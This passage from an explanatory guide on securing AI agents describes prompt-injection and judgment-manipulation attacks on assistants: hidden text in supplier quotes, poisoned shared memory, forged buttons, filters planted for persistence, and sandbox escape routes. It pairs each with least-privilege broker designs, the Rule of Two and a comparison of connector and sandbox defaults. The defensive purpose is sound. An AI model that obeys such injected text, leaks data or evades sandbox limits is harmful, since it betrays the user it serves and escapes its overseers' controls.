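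Surapani and colleagues warn that untrusted text can enter an assistant's long-term memory in one session and return in a later one as established fact. If several users share that memory, one user's session could influence another's. Stored text therefore has to keep the label it had when it arrived.

### Wrong answers

An assistant that can only read files can still cause a bad decision. Suppose Ruth asks it to compare quotes from three suppliers, and one supplier has hidden text in his quote to improve his ranking. The hidden text may change the recommendation, but no policy on tool calls would block it, because the assistant only reads the files Ruth chose and displays its answer.

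*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "judgment manipulation" and distinguishes it from cases where the agent mistakes data for a command. The agent has to read the quotes to compare them, so it can't simply ignore what they contain. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, the paper's requirement amounts to

*J*(*q*, *d*) = *J*(*q*, *d′*)

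whenever *d* and *d′* differ only in adversarial material that is irrelevant to the task. Hidden praise should not change the ranking, but a lower price should.

The requirement is hard to enforce because someone has to decide what is relevant. It also does not protect against plain lies, since a false delivery date is relevant to the comparison and a human reader might believe it too. Choi and colleagues mention related work in which applicants hid invented experience in their CVs to influence automated screening.

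Ruth can reduce the risk by having a separate model extract the price and delivery date from each quote and using ordinary software to compare them. One supplier's text then can't affect how the assistant reads the others. She can also ask to see the passages in the visible document that each figure came from. She still can't tell from either measure whether the supplier will deliver on time.

### Which of these are confused deputies?

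Some of these failures only resemble Hardy's confused-deputy problem, but others are instances of it, because a program uses its own authority on something another party designated.

| Failure | Authority used | Confused deputy in Hardy's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged button | The shopper's permission to click and buy | Yes |
| Forged colleague | Permission to change the code | No, deception about who gave the advice |
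| Upload to an attacker's account | Permission to read files and contact the service | Only in the looser sense that covers the contract email |
| Private conclusion with no attacker | Permission to read several records | No |
| Server with unexpected access | The server's default identity | No, although it could become one |
| Shared service account | The assistant's permission to read salaries | Yes |
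| Manipulated comparison | Ruth's own power to choose a supplier | No, deception of Ruth |

The forged button attack closely resembles the one on Tymshare's compiler. The attacker's review contains the number of a real button, and the agent's software looks up that number and clicks the button with the shopper's authority. A defence similar to Hardy's also works. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each button a random identifier, so an attacker can't name a button without knowing its identifier. Unlike a true capability, this protection depends on keeping the identifiers secret. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct identifiers in a separate test, the attack succeeded in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model.

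The case of the forged colleague is different because the assistant is not confused about which authority to use. Ruth did want it to change the code on her colleague's advice, and a convincing forged letter could fool a human programmer too. The remedy is to verify who wrote the message, because narrowing the assistant's permissions only limits the damage.

When the assistant works out the reason for Ruth's absences, nobody has deceived it and nobody else has chosen which records it uses. The failure is that the policy covers the records but not the conclusion drawn from them. With the manipulated comparison, the assistant might never use any authority beyond reading. Ruth reads the recommendation and signs the contract herself, so she has to make the last check on the supplier's claims.

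## What does least privilege look like for email, code and files?

Ruth can limit how much a hijacked assistant could do, even though she can't stop a supplier from lying in a quote. Her mail, code and files each need different limits. Meta has published a rule of thumb that is a good first test of any set of permissions.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent can have within one session, meaning a stretch of work that starts with an empty context:

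- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to have at most two of these three. If a task needs all three in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

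Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration for its rule, but the rule's third property includes making changes as well as leaking data. The rule therefore covers some attacks that the trifecta doesn't, such as the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's own support assistant the year after Meta published the rule. That assistant took requests from anyone, had access to accounts and could change their email addresses.

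Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it can send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

The assistant in that last version still sends mail, but Meta counts a property as absent once something limits it. This makes the rule usable, but security then depends mostly on the limit. If Ruth's list of trusted recipients contains a wrong address, her assistant satisfies the rule and can still send the contract to that address. An agent can also satisfy the rule while holding far more access than it needs, and Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

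The table gives one cautious setup for each kind of access. The row on hijacking covers the case where an attacker chooses every call the model proposes and the broker works correctly.

| | Email | Code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read recent mail and create drafts | Read one repository and push to the agent's own branches | Read files Ruth picks and save new versions in one private folder |
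| Broker checks | Date and sender of each message; no sending, forwarding, or changes to labels and filters | Repository, branch and network address | Who can read, edit or comment on each file; no sharing or deleting |
| Quarantined content | Mail from people outside Ruth's contacts | Bug reports and comments from outsiders | Documents that outsiders can edit or comment on |
| Ruth or a colleague approves | Every message before it goes out | New network addresses, and every merge | Each added file, and any change to an original |
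| Worst outcome if the model is hijacked | Ruth believes a false summary, or sends a draft containing private text | A reviewer misses a planted flaw, or source code leaks through an approved address | Ruth relies on a false answer or a corrupted new version |
| What Ruth loses | Automatic replies and searches of old mail | Unattended releases and some fixes | Searches across the whole drive |

### Email: the assistant drafts and Ruth sends

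Gmail has no scope that limits access to one label or one month, so the broker holds the token and adds the limit to every search. If Ruth asks about her accountant, the broker might return only messages from the last 90 days.

Login codes and password-reset messages need stricter treatment because a single one may be enough to take over another account. A filter that looks for phrases such as "reset your password" will miss some. A safer rule is for the broker to show the assistant only messages from senders in Ruth's contacts, and to keep automated services off that list. A reset message from a service she has forgotten about then stays hidden, even if nobody recognises it as one.

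Other mail goes to a quarantined model, which assigns each message to one of a fixed set of categories and can draft a reply. It receives only that message, so its draft can't contain anything from the rest of the mailbox. The main model handles the draft by reference.

If a team prefers to mark permitted messages with a label, the assistant must not be able to change labels. The tools Anthropic lists for Claude's Gmail connector include ones that add and remove labels, create filters and forward messages. A hijacked model could use these to relabel a hidden message and then read it, or to create a filter that keeps handling new mail after the conversation ends. Ruth's broker would refuse all of these calls.

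The broker also limits drafts to plain text, because a remote image could leak data as soon as Ruth opened the draft. She then sends each message from her own mail program, where she can see the real recipient and the full text. If this becomes tedious, she could let the broker send one kind of message without her review, such as a meeting confirmation in fixed wording to an existing client. The agent could then cause false confirmations to be sent, but it still could not leak a contract.

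In Meta's terms, this set-up has A and B without C. Google's Workspace MCP servers, which connect outside agents, follow a similar design and let an agent search mail and create drafts, according to Google. DragApp's *Gmail MCP Server*, a post on a software vendor's blog, listed ten tools on the Gmail server in July 2026. None of them sent mail, though Google may have added a tool that does since then. The draft tool can't yet attach files, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, so a hijacked model would have to paste the contract's text into the message. These limits come from the list of tools, so if the token itself permits sending, a program that obtained the token could bypass them.

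### What current connectors let a user restrict

Claude's Gmail connector could once only draft messages, but 9to5Google reports that it can now send them. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive. Owners of company accounts decide whether members can turn these prompts off, and users can disable individual tools. The document describes no way to limit Claude to one label or folder, so Claude can reach whatever the connected Google account can.

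ChatGPT has four levels of approval: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. It allows low-risk actions unless another setting overrides this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, editing a file and changing who can see something among the actions that may need further review. When a journalist tried sending an email for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT let him review the exact message and waited for him to click "Allow".

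These levels control only when ChatGPT asks for approval, not what it can access, and a user has to disconnect the app to remove access, as OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains. The user can't narrow the permissions much while connecting, either. Ruth could connect Gmail without Drive, but she would have to approve every permission that ChatGPT requests for Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

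Company administrators have finer controls. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes switches for individual read and write actions in many apps. Where these exist, an administrator can let ChatGPT search mail but not send it. Administrators can also choose whether actions that OpenAI adds later are on by default, and they can limit the copy of Google Drive that ChatGPT indexes to chosen folders. The folder limit may not apply when ChatGPT contacts Drive directly, so an administrator who selects one folder could wrongly believe that ChatGPT can't reach the rest of Drive.

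For Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, the administrator chooses which Microsoft permissions to request. An administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts then accepts or rejects the whole request. OpenAI also offers a control that hides Outlook messages with chosen sensitivity labels. Of all these settings, this is the closest to the label rule for Ruth's mail, but it shows every message without one of those labels.

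An administrator who adds a Google connector to Claude through a service account (an account for software instead of a person) can enter scopes in an optional field, for example to restrict the connector to reading Drive. If the administrator leaves the field empty, Anthropic requests the broad `cloud-platform` scope, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

### Code: one repository and a reviewed merge

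Ruth gives the broker a GitHub token for a single repository. The token can't be limited to particular branches, so the broker accepts pushes only to branches reserved for the agent. She also protects the main branch in the repository's settings, so code reaches it only through a pull request that a colleague has approved.

The agent's machine holds no production secrets, such as database passwords or the keys for releasing software. The company's automated tests need the same restriction. If they run on every branch, they run code that the agent wrote, so a hijacked agent could use them to read any secret they can access.

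Coding agents often need the internet to install packages. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy the company uses for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Ruth could do the same with a shorter list of approved sites, though her source code could still leak through any of them.

Bug reports from colleagues can go straight to the model, but a quarantined model first reduces an outsider's report to a category, a file and a line number. Meta's example of a fast internal coding agent removes A entirely by filtering everything the agent reads by author. Ruth's customers report many of her bugs, so that filter would exclude too many of the reports she needs.

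If the code is public and the machine is clean, the agent has nothing private to leak, so it has only A and C. If the code is private, the source itself is sensitive, so B is present too, and Ruth is relying on the closed network and the review to limit C. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to keep Codex's work on a separate branch and to review its changes like any other pull request. Ruth's colleague should check build scripts and package lists most carefully, because a small change there can cause many machines to run new code.

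### Which coding agents start in a sandbox?

A sandbox enforces the network and file limits on the agent's commands. The table compares the defaults documented between June and October 2026 for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The OpenClaw column comes from OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | No |
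| Network inside it | Each new domain needs approval | Off | Off |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders | A separate folder, away from the agent's usual workspace |
| What stays outside it | File and web tools, MCP servers and some helper programs | Web search and connected apps, which have their own settings | The main process, and any tool the user exempts |

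Claude Code still has its permission rules and automatic review when the sandbox is off. These check a command before it runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can do even if the checks wrongly allowed it.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. Users can block those files or, on some systems, mask them. If they mask them, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credentials to approved requests, much as OpenShell's supervisor does. Also by default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and Claude may retry a failed command outside it, subject to the usual permission rules. A company can switch off both behaviours.

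Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that users have to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary to cover the file tools and MCP servers as well. File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

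Codex has stricter defaults. Within the workspace, it also protects the folder where Git keeps its history and settings, so an ordinary command can't rewrite them. But if a user turns on network access, commands can reach any site unless the user also turns on a separate filter.

In the cloud version of Codex, a setup stage first installs the project's packages, with access to the network and to any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline by default. This suits Ruth's project well, unless the agent needs another package partway through.

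Once enabled, OpenClaw's sandbox tightly restricts the agent. It has no network access and hides the agent's usual workspace. By default, it also blocks attempts to connect folders that commonly hold credentials. OpenClaw's developers warn that it is "not a perfect security boundary", but the larger risk is probably that many users never turn it on.

### Files: chosen documents and new versions

For a document in Google Drive, Ruth can use the narrower scope that covers only files she opens with the app. For files on her own computer, the software can mount one folder as read-only. OpenClaw has a setting for this, which also turns off its tools for writing and editing.

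When the assistant needs to change a file, it saves a new version in a private folder and leaves the original alone. Ruth compares the two before replacing the original. The broker blocks the deletion of old versions, because a hijacked model could otherwise destroy the copy she needs to repair the damage. Keeping old versions doesn't protect against a leak or against an error she doesn't notice.

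Shared documents need the most care. A client who can edit a proposal can write instructions in it for the assistant, and so can someone who can only comment, since Claude can read comments and suggestions in Google Docs. When a user adds a Google Doc to a chat, Anthropic keeps it synced with the latest version, so a stranger's text may appear in it after Ruth has checked it.

Each time the assistant opens a file, the broker checks who can edit or comment on it. If any of them is an outsider, the text goes to a quarantined model, whose summary Ruth can read but the main model can't.

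A shared document can also carry data out. If a client can read the proposal, anything the assistant writes there reaches the client, even if the assistant never uses a send tool. The broker should treat each person who can read a file as a recipient of whatever the assistant saves in it.

This set-up has two modes under Meta's rule. With Ruth's own documents, the assistant has B and a limited form of C. With documents that outsiders can edit, it has A and B, and the broker blocks writing. Ruth can no longer ask the assistant questions such as "Which of my files mentions the March deadline?" Ordinary search software can partly make up for this by showing her a list of matching files, so she can pick which to open.

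### When an assistant needs all three

One objection to the Rule of Two is that it restricts the work Ruth got an assistant to do, which is to read strangers' mail, consult her records and reply. Meta concedes that some requests need all three properties. It also expects problems with background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. ChatGPT can already start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start one by sending an email. The task pauses if an action needs approval, so it wouldn't save Ruth much work if she had to approve every reply.

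Meta's main reply is to have a person supervise the agent. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Results from Anthropic's paid testers support that objection when approval prompts are frequent. Those testers were approving shell commands, so it is less clear that people do as badly when reviewing a few drafts a day that go out under their own names. Meta also accepts other reliable checks in place of a person, and a broker's list of recipients could serve as one.

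Another option is to split the work between two sessions. One session can read the stranger's email without access to anything private, and a fresh session can consult Ruth's records without seeing the email. This works only if the first session passes on values from a restricted set instead of free text.

Meta also describes changing an agent's permissions partway through a task. An agent might begin by searching the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Any hostile text from the web is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Silverlock's accounting agent loses its access to the support desk in a similar way.

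The objection holds for a whole morning's work, but not for most of the steps in it. The assistant can find the accountant's reply by reading only one person's mail, and it needs nothing private to tell a stranger the opening hours. All three properties are present when answering a stranger requires something from Ruth's own records, as with the contract email. How often that happens varies by inbox, and it largely determines how many messages Ruth still has to check herself.
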